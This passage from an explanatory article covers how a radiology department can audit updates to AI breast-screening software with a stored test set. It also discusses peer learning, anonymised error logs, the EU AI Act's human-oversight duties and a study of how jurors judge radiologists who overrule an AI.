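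Such a set needs far fewer cancers than a comparison of two periods, because the old and new versions analyse the same images. Suppose a department stores 300 confirmed cancers, of which the old version misses 30 and the new one 45. If the two results came from different groups of patients, the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.06). But because the images are the same, the department can see that the new version missed 20 cancers that the old one had found, and found only 5 that the old one had missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4 times in 1,000. Detecting a change of this size would take about 260 stored cancers, which a service that screens 25,000 women a year finds in about 18 months.

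The department can rerun the test set on the day of an update, before the new version handles any patients. The contract with the maker has to allow this. The department should not give the maker the images, because later versions may then do well on them as a result of being trained on them.

Testing on a stored set of images can reveal a change in the software but not in the patients or the machines. At the London sites, a test on mammograms from 2016 would have given the same reassuring result every time, because few of them came from the new machines. The department has to add recent images whenever it changes its equipment, and keep monitoring the recall rate.

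The test set should include interval cancers that were visible on the earlier image, because a set containing only cancers that the department's readers found can't show whether the AI helps with the ones they miss. It also needs healthy patients, because a new version could find more cancers by marking more areas overall. The department should score the position and the label of each mark separately, because an update could detect the same number of cancers but call more of them benign, and a single sensitivity figure wouldn't show that.

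The set also tests the AI without radiologists. A new version that marks slightly fewer cancers may do more harm than its score suggests if radiologists miss most of the cancers it leaves unmarked. Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued in another editorial that researchers should evaluate the whole diagnostic system and not only the algorithm, AuntMinnie reports. A department can do this by having a few radiologists read part of the set with the new version's output, although they will start to remember the images if they do this often.

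### Peer learning and its limits

The log also provides better cases for peer learning, the ungraded discussion of errors that many departments hold, because the group can see the radiologist's reading before and after the AI's output. The organiser could show the image alone, ask everyone to write down a reading, then reveal the AI's marks and ask again. Radiologists who change a right answer to a wrong one would learn more from this exercise than from a lecture on automation bias.

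But peer learning can't measure how often errors happen. Like the older audits, it covers only errors that somebody noticed, and errors that the AI and the radiologist share are the least likely to be noticed. Ten dismissed cancers in a year could be ten out of 50 correct marks or ten out of 500, so the denominator has to come from the random sample.

Discussion also helps more with misread findings than with missed ones. A radiologist can learn that a certain pattern of calcium calls for a biopsy, but telling her to look more carefully has rarely helped. The meeting doesn't change the software, so someone has to report its errors to the maker and ask whether the next version will correct them.

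The audit is in tension with the no-blame rule, because radiologists will submit fewer of their own errors if they think a manager will use the log to rank them. A sensible arrangement is to remove names from the audit figures, give radiologists their own results privately, and agree in advance on the rare circumstances, such as a pattern of serious errors, in which the head of department may see an individual's results.

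### Legal duties and liability

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most AI readers. Under Article 14, the maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is much too short for a breast-screening audit, because the next screen may be three years away. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

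Bernstein's group, which ran the experiment with fake AI results on chest films, has also studied how jurors might judge a radiologist who missed what an AI had flagged. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), members of the public read about a patient suing a radiologist over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the story said about the AI. Participants sided with the patient more often if the AI had flagged the abnormality than if it had missed it too. They read a short story rather than sitting through a trial with expert witnesses, so the size of the effect in court is unknown. The result adds to the legal risk of recording disagreements with the AI, but an audit could also help a radiologist in court. A lawyer can use its figures to show how many of the AI's marks were false and how often other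 radiologists rejected them.
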